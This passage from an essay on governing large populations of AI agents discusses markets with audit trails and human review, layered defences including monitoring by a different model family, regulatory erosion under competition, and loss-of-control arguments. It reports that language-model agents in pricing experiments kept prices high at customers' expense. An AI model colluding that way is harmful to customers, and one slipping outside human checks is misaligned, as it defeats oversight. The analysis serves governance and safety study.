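When thousands of agents contribute to a result, it may be impossible to supervise them all from one place or to work out which ones caused harm. Tomašev and colleagues, including Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, therefore want to use markets to give agents good incentives. Agents would trade in a controlled environment with records that auditors could check, and their reputations would affect who dealt with them. Agents could reach outside data only through approved channels, and people would review their actions before they affected real systems.

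The market is one of four layers of protection, along with the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation. Several imperfect layers can work well if they fail for different reasons. If each layer independently missed 10 per cent of dangerous actions, only one in 10,000 would get past all four, but one in ten would if every layer missed the same actions. Anderson warns that copies of one model may fail together, so he recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from another family.

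Markets can also cause the problem. In the pricing experiments, language-model agents kept prices high at their customers' expense, and in Critch's stories competition drives people out of the economy. But the result depends on the rules of the market. If every company had to keep human checks, none would lose business to its rivals by doing so. Critch himself supports market-like competition to find better ways of regulating AI.

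Such rules may be harder to maintain than to design. Reviewing agents' actions takes time, so a company that let its agents operate outside the controlled market might gain an advantage over companies that didn't. Krier and his colleagues' proposal depends on a regulator that can resist this competitive pressure, while Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to weaken regulators. They disagree more about whether institutions can stay strong enough to govern markets than about whether markets can work.

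### What each argument needs

The loss-of-control argument comes closest to the claim that a leaderless collective can act beyond its members' understanding and control. The two differ because people might understand a process perfectly and still be unable to stop it. None of the three arguments requires people to be ignorant of the process or the collective to have a central source of coherence, though either could affect how events turned out.

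| | Collective intelligence | Emergent agency | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability beyond any member's | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| A goal of the group's own | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| A seat of coherence | Not needed, though a coordinator may help | Not needed if interactions keep the group's behaviour coherent | Not needed, and a strong one might prevent the loss |
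| Members' ignorance | Not needed | Not needed, though it may let the goal go unnoticed | Not needed, though it makes a timely response less likely |
| What would count against it | Well-connected groups do no better than their best member across a wide range of tasks | Members' own goals and rules predict a group's response to new conditions at least as well as a group goal does | People repeatedly manage to restrain all competitors before control is lost, or human checks cost almost nothing |
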